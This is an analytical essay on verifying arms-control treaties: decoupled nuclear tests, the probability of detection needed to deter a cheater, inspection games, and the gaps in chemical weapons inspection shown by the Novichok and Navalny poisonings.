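Detecting an event is easier than proving that it was a nuclear test. Leith assumes that identifying an explosion takes a signal half a magnitude unit larger than detecting it does. He mentions a 100-ton chemical explosion, set off in 2000 to calibrate instruments, that analysts' methods classified as an earthquake. The National Research Council considers the gap much smaller now, because nearby stations record the high frequencies that distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Even so, confirming that a very small explosion was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or an on-site inspection.

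### The dispute over 1 to 10 kilotons

Yields from 1 to 10 kilotons matter most to weapon designers. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as saying that tests in this range would be adequate for most new designs. This is also the range experts disagree about.

Leith, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, concluded that a country with thick salt deposits could build a cavity for a test of more than 10 kilotons, and one with only hard rock could build a cavity for up to about 10. He pointed to large underground halls and storage caverns around the world. He considered the monitoring network a cheater's main obstacle, ahead of geology and engineering. Turnbull, who also wrote on clandestine testing, agreed that cavities could hide yields well above a kiloton.

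The seismology subcommittee, chaired by Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, looked at much the same evidence and came to the opposite conclusion, that hiding decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons is "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States.

The disagreement is partly about what can be inferred from existing caverns. Norway's underground Olympic ice arena spans 61 metres, but it lies only 25 to 50 metres down, far too shallow to contain more than a tiny nuclear explosion. Leith also assumed the smaller of the two cavity sizes proposed for hard rock. For the larger size, which the subcommittee used, his account of the engineering implies that construction would become difficult at half a kiloton rather than 1 kiloton.

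They also disagree about containment. Leith cites the French tests in the Pacific, where 121 of 140 nuclear explosions showed no sign of a leak. But only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have fired decoupled nuclear tests, so the French explosions were presumably packed. The National Research Council considers containment methods for packed explosions largely irrelevant to decoupled ones.

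Leith also suggested that an overloaded hard-rock cavity might still muffle explosions of 5 to 15 kilotons by a factor of 45. That figure came from the same kind of computer models that greatly overestimated the muffling at Azgir.

Turnbull cited two Soviet nuclear explosions in mines, in 1972 and 1979, as real cases of evasion, but seismic stations had recorded both. The first was a 2.1-kiloton industrial explosion that 47 stations detected. The second was a 0.3-kiloton explosion in soft rock, which explains its weak signal without muffling.

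The subcommittee makes the stronger case about tests above a kiloton in hard rock, because Leith's case needs several optimistic assumptions to be true together. Its conclusion is still a judgement, since nobody has ever tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. Both sides expect the monitors to catch a test above 10 kilotons across most of Eurasia, and accept that a careful evader might hide one well below a kiloton.

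The main committee was more cautious than the subcommittee. It considered evasion credible "below a few kilotons worldwide" and up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. In a Heritage Foundation discussion published as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), Paul Robinson, a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, welcomed this as a retreat from a 2002 study, which had put the limit at 1 or 2 kilotons. He also objected that an evader would avoid known test sites and choose somewhere remote. This is a fair objection to relying on the low limits at Novaya Zemlya, although an evader who moved elsewhere would have more construction to hide.

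### From Geneva to the Senate

The cavity idea quickly became a diplomatic problem. At the Geneva test-ban talks, the American delegation reported that a huge cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 100 or more, and Latter presented the theory there in December 1959. The delegation also suggested that a cheater could hide a test in a large earthquake. The National Research Council now dismisses that method because the evader might wait years for the earthquake, and filtering could separate the two signals. According to a National Academies history, the Soviet delegation rejected these claims as an attempt to prevent agreement, while opponents of a ban in Washington eagerly used them to support their case.

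The talks took place during a pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about verification among the pressures against the pause.

By early 1963 the argument was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either figure. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept. Inspections also offered opportunities for spying. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Muffled explosions were only part of the reason, since seismologists also had trouble telling ordinary underground tests from earthquakes.

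The same kind of dispute delayed the 1974 treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. Some opponents feared that ratifying the treaty would lead to a complete ban. They needed just over a third of the votes in the Senate to block it, because treaties require a two-thirds majority.

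Robinson, who led the American delegation from 1988 to 1990, remembers the end of that dispute as a success for verification. The two countries tried out the proposed methods together before accepting them, and the Senate then approved the treaty unanimously. This account is consistent with the article, since joint trials can settle doubts that opponents had earlier exaggerated.

In 1999 the Senate refused to approve the comprehensive ban. Opponents had argued that other countries could test secretly, mainly in cavities, while the United States complied. Robinson testified that this would leave the United States at "an intolerable disadvantage". His argument did not depend on cavities working, because it also covered tests too small for any network to detect. Sykes attacked the opponents' claims in a 2000 article, "False and Misleading Claims about Verification".

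Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification*, which shares its title with the 1993 article, follows these controversies from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to Daley, she argues that monitoring technology limits what people can plausibly claim but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. He applies this to cavities, where opponents of a ban could assume favourable rock, easy construction and no leaks, then treat any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how hard the scheme would be and what a cheater would lose if caught. Both sides were arguing from real uncertainty, and neither could derive its standard of proof from the science.

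### The 2026 accusation against China

The argument returned in early February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US Under Secretary of State, claimed that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Batool reports in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the organisation that runs the test-ban monitoring network publicly rejected the claim, saying the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Batool argues that Washington can use such accusations to press China into talks and to make a return to American testing seem normal.

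The network's lack of a detection is strong evidence against a packed explosion of 100 tons or more, but much weaker evidence against a decoupled one. China's Lop Nor test site has no thick salt, so the hard-rock figures apply, and they imply that a decoupled test of a few hundred tons could have escaped distant stations in 2010. Monitors watch Lop Nor more closely than most of Asia, which makes a test there harder to hide but not impossible.

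But one would also expect no signals if China had tested nothing, so their absence can't support DiNanno's claim either. This evidence leaves the accusation unproven. A clear seismic record of an explosion together with radioactive xenon could change that. So could an on-site inspection, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

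## How likely must detection be to deter a cheater?

A 20 percent chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet for a government that would lose more than four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. Even certain detection may not deter a government that expects no punishment. Deterrence therefore depends on the cheater's gains and losses as well as on the monitors' instruments, but public arguments about verification have mostly been about which violations the monitors must catch.

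### Three standards

The strictest standard is near-certainty of catching any violation, however small. The Livermore paper that called a verifiable test ban a contradiction in terms used this standard. So did James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence, who said of the test ban, "I do not believe that the zero level is verifiable". Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, quotes him among the treaty's critics. But total certainty is unobtainable, as the preface to Krass's book on verification points out. So many officials have asked only that verification catch violations large enough to matter.

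This is called "adequate" or "effective" verification. Its best-known definition comes from Paul Nitze, a US negotiator of the INF Treaty. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009), an article about a proposed ban on making material for nuclear weapons, quotes this definition. It says that the United States should detect any militarily significant violation of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". During the START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that monitors should detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Fetter (1998) uses almost the same definition as Nitze in a draft report on eliminating weapons of mass destruction.

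Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on who is cheating. Ford reckoned that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, secret material for another 30 wouldn't entirely upset the balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. In a world that had abolished them, even one hidden bomb would be significant, so Nitze's standard would be almost as demanding as requiring near-certain detection.

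In 1999 Fred Eimer, an American arms control official, said that for the test ban, a presidential directive required the United States to be able to identify and attribute "evasively conducted nuclear explosions of about a few kilotons", with high confidence and in broad areas of the globe. The physicist Richard Garwin's Senate testimony that year helps explain why the directive specified a few kilotons. He said a country building its first weapons might want a 5-kiloton bomb, and that useful tests towards a hydrogen bomb would exceed about 10 kilotons. He accepted that nobody could rule out smaller tests on the way to a hydrogen bomb, but thought they would be of minimal use.

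Nitze's requirement that detection come "in time" matters as much as the size of the violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the mathematics of inspection, defines a "critical time" as the longest an illegal activity can go undetected without defeating the agreement's objectives. If a state needs three months to turn stolen nuclear material into a bomb, a yearly inventory might be certain to reveal the theft but still come too late. Daley makes the same point about AI, where detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning.

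A third standard is deterrence, which allows monitors to miss some violations as long as the risk of detection makes cheating unattractive. In 1972, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, set the aim of deterring diversion of that material "by the risk of early detection" (quoted in Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020, *Inspection Games over Time*). Two American scientific societies argued similarly about the test ban in 1999, saying that "no nation could rely upon successfully concealing a program of nuclear testing", without claiming that monitors would catch every test.

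### When cheating stops paying

To see how much risk is enough, let G be what a government gains if it cheats undetected, L what it loses if monitors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Count the value of complying as zero. The average result of cheating is then:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which happens when:

p > G / (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is G / 5G, or 20 percent. The table shows how quickly the threshold rises as the loss shrinks relative to the gain.

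| What the cheater expects | Loss compared with gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy punishment | 4 times the gain | Over 20% |
| Punishment that matches the gain | Equal | Over 50% |
| A very large gain | One-ninth of the gain | Over 90% |
| A decisive gain | One ninety-ninth of the gain | Over 99% |
| No punishment | Zero | Even 100% only breaks even |

The bottom rows show when it is reasonable to want near-certain detection. A government that thinks a secret arsenal would win it a war, or save it from losing one, will cheat even if it is very likely to be caught. For most smaller violations, insisting on near-certainty means rejecting treaties that would have deterred the cheater anyway.

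The formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain. If detection comes too late to prevent the gain, the cheater keeps G but still suffers the loss L, and the threshold becomes G / L. With a loss four times the gain, the threshold rises from 20 to 25 percent. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter the cheater, because the gain would still outweigh the loss.

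All three quantities are also the cheater's own estimates. Keeping a monitoring capability entirely secret may help catch more violations, but the capability won't deter anyone who doesn't suspect it exists. Even a vague suspicion can help deter cheating. Sykes argues that a secret tester could measure the noise at the official monitoring stations and work out what they would miss, but would have to be more careful because there might be other stations it didn't know about. The formula also leaves out the cheater's temperament. It treats a small chance of disaster and a large chance of a modest loss as equivalent if the average loss is the same, but many governments would not.

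Outsiders can only guess at G and L, which differ from country to country. This caused a dispute at the IAEA. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that setting a required detection probability for one state amounts to assuming something about its gains and losses, so a single probability can't reflect the different incentives of several states. When IAEA administrators tried to set one anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett said that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The formula supports his point, since a uniform 20 percent target would deter every state only if each expected to lose at least about four times what it could gain.

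### Combining the risks

As in the Livermore missile example, each step of a scheme adds to the overall risk of discovery. Five independent steps, each with a 20 percent risk, give an overall risk of 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). By the formula above, a 20 percent risk deters only a cheater whose loss if caught would be more than four times the gain, but at 67 percent a loss of half the gain is enough.

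A weakness that all the steps share can lower that figure a good deal. Suppose the same satellites watch all five sites, and there is an even chance that the cheater knows when they pass overhead. A cheater who knows can hide every step, so the risk is zero. One who doesn't know faces a 40 percent risk at each step. The average risk per step is still 20 percent, but the overall chance of discovery is:

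½ × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.46

The overall chance of detection is 46 percent instead of 67. If the satellites either caught all five steps or missed all five, the chance would be only 20 percent, and the last four steps would add nothing to it.

Before multiplying the sensors' probabilities, an analyst should therefore look for anything that could defeat several of them at once. Negotiators also have a reason to prefer adding a different kind of sensor to adding more of the same kind. Camouflage at the mine entrance might hide a secret nuclear test from a satellite camera, but it would not stop xenon from leaking.

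### What does an alarm mean?

Monitoring systems also raise alarms about governments that have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of inspected activities are violations, and that the system raises an alarm for 90 percent of violations and 5 percent of lawful activities. Out of 1,000 activities, 10 are violations, and 9 of these set off an alarm. About 50 of the 990 lawful activities do too. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are for actual violations.

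A more suspicious government, which believed beforehand that 20 percent of such activities were violations, would raise its estimate to 82 percent after the same alarm. Two governments can therefore agree on the evidence and on how well the instruments work, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates also finds signs of a violation, the probability of a violation rises from 15 percent to 77 percent. This is one argument for challenge inspections and for waiting for their results before making an accusation.

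In August 1997 the United States acted quickly on a suspected Russian nuclear test. Russia had been active at its Novaya Zemlya test site on 14 August, in what Sykes believes was a permitted experiment that released no nuclear energy. Two days later there was a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. According to Sykes, the US government first located it using only two seismic stations, and someone entered the position of an old nuclear test as the location. On 18 August the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. Yet the test-ban network's data centre had placed the tremor well offshore within hours of it happening. In November the CIA said that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but still wouldn't say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

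Sykes was a committed supporter of the treaty, but the CIA's later statement confirms his main point. The activity at the site and the tremor looked like evidence of the same test, but each had an innocent explanation. The activity was weak evidence to begin with, because Russia had carried out several such experiments at the site.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as damaging relations. If other governments punish on the strength of an alarm alone, an honest party also runs a risk, which we can call f. Complying is then worth −f × L instead of zero, and the threshold becomes:

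p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

If a government loses four times as much by being caught as it gains by cheating undetected, a 5 percent false-alarm rate raises the chance of detection needed to deter it from 20 to 24 percent. If an honest government were as likely to set off an alarm as a cheater, it would have no reason to stay honest.

### Choosing when to inspect

So far p has been fixed, but inspectors can change it by choosing when and where to look, and a cheater can react. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. Researchers began using them in about 1961 to study a nuclear test ban, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996). After 1968, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons led researchers to pay more attention to measurement errors.

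In the RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as suspicious tremors. In a small version of his game, the inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the cheater can see whether the inspector has come. The cheater gains 1 point for an undetected violation and loses 1 point if caught. Let x be the chance that the inspector visits in the first month.

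A cheater who acts at once gains (1 − x) − x on average, or 1 − 2x. A cheater who waits sees whether the inspector comes. If the visit happens in the first month, the second month is safe and the cheater gains 1 point. If it doesn't, the inspector will come in the second month, so the cheater stays honest and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth x on average. The inspector does best by making the two plans equally unattractive:

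1 − 2x = x, so x = 1/3

The cheater then gains an average of 1/3 of a point. If the inspector tossed a coin instead, the cheater could gain an average of 1/2 by waiting, because an early visit leaves the second month unguarded.

Raising the penalty for getting caught from 1 point to 4 cuts the cheater's average gain to 1/6 of a point. No penalty brings it to zero, because the cheater can comply until the inspector has used up the visit, then cheat safely. This weakness, which the simple threshold above doesn't show, affects any small, fixed quota of visible inspections, including the three or seven a year that Moscow and Washington argued about in 1963.

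Inspectors often don't know whether a violation has already taken place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to cheaters who violate several times for different rewards, such as stealing nuclear material in batches until there is enough for a bomb. Von Stengel found that, under certain assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best schedule depends only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector can follow it without knowing how many violations have gone undetected.

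In Dresher's game the cheater also acts at random and sometimes cheats while inspections remain. In 1966 Michael Maschler let the inspector announce the odds of inspection in advance, though not the dates, and commit to them. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership" and shows that the cheater then complies for as long as any inspections remain. The cheater has to believe the commitment, but an inspector who sees everyone complying will be tempted to save money by skipping visits. Writing the inspection rate into the treaty would make it harder to skip them.

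*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, uses the idea to correct earlier models, which treated every gain for one side as a loss for the other. The chapter points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that most parties comply most of the time. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada had already looked for simple rules an inspector could announce when false alarms are possible.

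Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which the cheater gains time. In a simple version, inspectors check everything at the end of the year and can also make one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. To limit the cheater's gain most, they should choose among the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A cheater can then expect to go undetected for at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, compared with a full year without the surprise visit. A visit announced for midyear would limit the cheater to six months, so most of the benefit here comes from having the visit at all.

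In this example, a would-be cheater does better to comply if the penalty outweighs 11/6 quarters of undetected gain. The same odds are best for the inspectors whether or not the penalty is that large, so they can plan their one visit without knowing its size. But they would need to estimate the cheater's gains and losses to know whether one visit is enough to deter cheating.

### What happens after detection?

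All these calculations assume that getting caught leaves the cheater worse off. Fred Iklé, a RAND researcher who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, challenged that assumption in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), where he wrote that a violator might be able to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

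His objection fits easily into the formula. Let r be the chance that other governments respond effectively once they detect a violation, and suppose that the cheater keeps the gain if they don't. Cheating stops paying only when:

p × r > G / (G + L)

If the cheater's potential loss is four times its potential gain, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must exceed 20 percent to deter it. If the cheater puts the chance of a response at 25 percent, the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent. If it puts the chance of a response below 20 percent, no monitoring system can deter the violation.

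Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's reasons for expecting weak responses. People around the world soon forget violations. The injured country may have other policies towards the violator that it doesn't want to endanger. Political and economic sanctions probably won't work without military measures, and even those may not deter if they are only "restorative", putting the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty. The cheater then gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought punitive measures, such as an arms build-up that left the violator worse off than before, would deter better. But the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

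The history of Soviet-American agreements gave critics some support for this view. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complains that Soviet violations had not "been deterred", and cites the SS-25 missile, which it says broke the unratified SALT II treaty. If that charge was right, better detection wouldn't have solved the problem, because Americans already knew about the missile.

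Opponents of arms control have sometimes used Iklé's question as if it had no answer. Roberts replies that Iklé himself proposed a programme to deter evasion, and that by 2001 governments had many more ways to respond. Treaties had their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council could act when those failed. Sanctions had also become more precise. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, credited them with helping to persuade its leaders to accept American demands. But that success didn't last, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

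A stronger reply is that a country that learns of a violation early enough can make it less useful, so it doesn't always have to punish the cheater or find allies who will. Roberts points out that the United States, which gave up its biological weapons in 1969, would not rebuild them to answer a Russian violation, but it can prepare defences. Defences lower G instead of raising L. If they halve a gain that was a quarter of the loss, the required chance of detection falls from 20 to about 11 percent. Nitze's standard already covers this, because it requires detection early enough to deny the cheater the benefit. This approach works less well when the violation brings a decisive advantage quickly or when no good defence exists.

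Roberts remained doubtful about enforcement. He found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating country. He noted that in treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. In a later working paper for Deep Cuts, an international commission on arms control, Ifft names Iran alongside those two countries and calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

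Weak evidence makes a response even less likely. Iklé wanted proof that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts found that by 2001 many American allies doubted Washington's accusations, partly because earlier ones had failed to convince them. He also suspected that some governments preferred arguing about the evidence to joining the punishment.

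## Could chemical weapons be made unnoticed inside commercial industry?

A government could probably make the ingredients of chemical weapons in its commercial industry without inspectors being able to prove it. Hiding an arsenal would be harder, because the government would also have to turn the ingredients into poison, load the poison into munitions and store them. Poisoning one person takes very little of this work, and inspections offer almost no protection against it.

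Chemical weapons production has no single signature comparable to the seismic waves of a nuclear test. Many of the ingredients, called precursors, also go into ordinary products such as pesticides and plastics, and the same equipment can often make both. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation* (1993) that neither the equipment nor the ingredients reliably distinguish lawful from illegal production. It estimated that more than 100 countries were capable of making simple chemical weapons, whether or not they wanted to.

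### What countries must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explains that the definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical, including undiscovered ones, unless the owner has a permitted use for that type and quantity. Permitted uses include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

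Inspectors can't keep track of every toxic chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon, but the rules on declarations and routine inspections are mostly based on the lists.

| Category | What it contains | A country must declare a plant that makes more than |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons, and their closest ingredients, with little or no civilian use | 100 grams a year |
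| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry typically makes in small quantities | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with large commercial markets that have served as weapons or could help make them | 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Most of the rest of the chemical industry | 200 tonnes a year, or less for some types |

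A country may produce up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.

### Inspections and managed access

On a routine inspection of a commercial plant, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the plant's records and production lines with its declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. An agreement specific to the plant may keep inspectors out of some areas.

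A challenge inspection can go to any site, declared or not. The accused government must let the inspectors in unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, cancels the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Governments are supposed to try to settle their concerns first by questioning the other government, which has ten days to reply.

During a challenge inspection, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, it can close off rooms, cover equipment, or allow laboratories to test samples only for listed chemicals. It must still make every reasonable effort to let the inspectors do their job. But a cheater hiding a violation can make the same refusals as an honest company guarding a trade secret, and give the same reason.

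### The 1994 assessment

While the United States was deciding whether to ratify the treaty, its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned an independent assessment from a panel of six experts. Mengel, Dee and colleagues (1994) worked through 13 scenarios in *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment*.

The panel had the professional experience that Melman's evasion teams lacked. William Dee had spent 35 years with the US Army, much of it developing chemical weapons, and had inspected Iraqi weapons sites for the United Nations. Leo Zeftel had worked for 38 years at the chemical company DuPont. He and William Mengel had taken part in trial inspections. The other members included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and Fred Eimer, the arms control official who later described the test-ban directive.

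The panel asked which violations might go undetected, how hard each would be to carry out, and where the treaty's verification rules were strong or weak. It judged each scenario first on the treaty's own provisions, then with the help of American intelligence.

The panel's two main assumptions were that the OPCW would have sound procedures and skilled inspectors, and that the United States would have at least satellite photographs. It also assumed that the cheater wanted weapons an army could use. The table gives the panel's verdicts on 11 of the scenarios.

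| Scenario | The panel's verdict |
|---|---|
| Weapons at an undeclared storage site | No reliable way to deter, detect and confirm it, though the possibility of a challenge inspection may deter |
| Undeclared weapons at a declared storage site | Equipment that examines munitions without opening them may deter it |
| Poison from an undeclared plant | Intelligence is unlikely to find the plant; if it does, sampling will probably expose the violation, given enough access |
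| Poison from small undeclared plants | A real opportunity for a cheater, with no routine inspections |
| Poison from a declared weapons plant that should have closed | The treaty's provisions are adequate to deter and detect it |
| Too much poison from a permitted small facility | Possible in theory, but inspectors' full access could deter significant violations |
| More ingredients from a declared commercial plant than it reports | No practical way to detect it |
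| Unreported ingredients from a declared commercial plant | Inspections are unlikely to deter it much or to give clear proof |
| Ingredients from an undeclared commercial plant | Finding the plant is the hardest part, and conclusive proof is unlikely |
| An unlisted poison from an undeclared plant | No violation unless the intended use is illegal or the maker can't justify it; routine inspections don't apply, and sampling may miss it |
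| Poison or munitions diverted from a destruction site | Impractical if inspectors use all the available provisions |

The verdicts on verification are most favourable for sites that inspectors know about and can enter freely. At a destruction site, for example, inspectors are permanently present, and nobody has a commercial reason to keep them away from the chemical agents.

Verification is judged weakest at commercial plants because evidence found there can have an innocent explanation. Traces of a nerve agent at a pesticide factory would be very hard to explain, but a large stock of a legal ingredient might be waiting for a customer, and an unreported ingredient might only reflect a mistake on a form. Mengel and colleagues therefore wanted inspectors to learn to follow materials through a plant, from purchase to shipment.

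For unlisted chemicals, the panel blamed choices made in the negotiations. The negotiators had set the reporting thresholds well above what the panel considered a militarily significant amount, to avoid covering too many ordinary plants. To protect commercial secrets, they had also let an inspected country restrict the analysis of samples. The panel recommended that laboratories be able to screen samples for signs of highly toxic unlisted chemicals. It also suggested that a country requesting a challenge inspection draw the site boundary as tightly as possible, leaving the host less room to restrict access.

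### Why a whole programme is harder to hide

The panel's most reassuring finding was that a country with a secret supply of poison still has to fill and seal munitions, then move, store and guard them, before it has a usable weapon. Each step gives inspectors or intelligence agencies another chance to notice the work. Doing it all at a commercial plant makes the plant larger and less like its neighbours, and doing it elsewhere means transporting the poison, which could also be noticed.

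This is Melman's argument about the evader's many tasks, but it is weaker here, because an extra step adds to the risk of discovery only if someone has a fair chance of noticing it. The panel gave no probabilities, and its verdicts suggest that some of the later steps are also hard to detect. For example, it had found no reliable way to detect a hidden store, and AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions there that year.

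The panel may have been too pessimistic about intelligence, because it relied only on satellite photographs and treated other sources as uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment expected detection to depend on combining many sources, including defectors. A programme that makes, fills and stores weapons employs more people who could talk than one that only makes ingredients.

### Was that good enough for the Senate?

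The Office of Technology Assessment was more hopeful than the panel about catching a cheater at a known plant. It concluded that a cheater's ability to hide production of mustard gas and nerve agents there was "probably limited". It noted that production leaves residues that can last for weeks or even years, and that laboratories can detect them at a few parts per trillion.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The panel also thought that sampling would probably expose a plant making nerve agents if inspectors got far enough inside. It was most pessimistic about ingredients, which have lawful uses, and about plants nobody knew to inspect. The Office of Technology Assessment added that there might be too many sites to visit and that chemical tests sometimes give false positives. It warned that "good detectability in principle does not necessarily mean high-confidence detection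 in practice".

The Office of Technology Assessment also advised against relying on a single point of inspection, even a crucial one, because a cheater could then concentrate on defeating it. Inspectors looking for chemical weapons have no target as good as Melman's gyroscope factories, so the office wanted several kinds of inspection, all of which a cheater would have to get past.

Both sides in the Senate could find support in these judgements. Opponents, led by Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that nobody could verify the treaty and that the most dangerous governments would cheat or refuse to join. They also objected to the burden on American companies. Supporters replied that the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, and the treaty would require other countries to do the same and open their plants to inspection. In September 1996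 the committee recommended approval, subject to seven conditions and 11 declarations. The Senate approved the treaty the following April by 74 votes to 26.

The treaty's supporters had the better case by the test the Office of Technology Assessment applied to nuclear testing, which compares a treaty with having none. Without the treaty, the United States would have had no general right to inspect foreign chemical plants, and it would still have planned to give up its own chemical weapons. The opponents were right, however, that a determined cheater could hide a good deal.

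Some of the weaknesses also followed from other things American negotiators wanted. Mengel and colleagues describe the United States as balancing verification against protecting sensitive information and limiting the cost of carrying out the treaty. The same rules applied to American companies, so giving inspectors freer access to a suspicious foreign factory would also have given them freer access to companies such as DuPont.

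### Poisons outside the schedules

The Novichok nerve agents show that the gap for unlisted chemicals was real. The Soviet Union developed them in the 1980s as part of a vast secret weapons programme, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, but the treaty's members did not agree to add them to the schedules until November 2019.

In 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. In August 2020 another Novichok agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The OPCW confirmed the type of poison in both cases but did not formally find Russia in violation, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. In December 2025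 an independent British inquiry held Russia responsible for Sturgess's death, as Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reports. Russia denies involvement in the poisonings.

These cases support only part of the 1994 analysis. They confirm that a dangerous poison can stay outside the schedules for decades, but no public finding links the poison to a commercial plant. The panel also assumed that a cheater wants weapons for an army, which leaves out assassination. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison and doesn't have to fill shells or build a storage depot, so most of the steps that might reveal a larger programme never happen. Adding the Novichok agents to the schedules didn't prevent the attack on Navalny nine months later.

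Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) called poisoning "highly likely the cause of death". Russia had attributed the death to natural causes. It dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" and said the toxin fell outside the chemical treaty, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

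Russia's legal argument is weak, because the treaty's definition covers any toxic chemical meant to kill, whether or not it comes from an animal. Rampling, the British representative, said the OPCW's Director-General had confirmed that epibatidine was covered. But many toxins covered by the treaty are not on its schedules, so they are not subject to routine declarations and inspections, as Barry de Vries points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026).

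Germany drew a larger conclusion from the poisoning, telling the Executive Council that it revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme, besides Novichok (Korczynski 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The public evidence doesn't establish that, because finding a toxin in one man's body doesn't show how much of it exists or who made it. Meduza could not tell whether the five governments had evidence other than the laboratory results. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that epibatidine was too difficult and expensive to make for use on a battlefield.

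The war in Ukraine has tested another of the panel's scenarios. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Mengel and colleagues warned that a government could therefore build up a military stock and claim it was for the police, and that inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

Ukraine had recorded more than 12,500 cases of Russian forces using riot control agents by March 2026, according to *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026). Laboratories working for the OPCW found tear gas or related chemicals in the grenades and samples they examined. The count comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but the laboratory results support the claim that someone used tear gas at the front. The evidence came from the battlefield after the violation, without any inspection of a factory or storage site.

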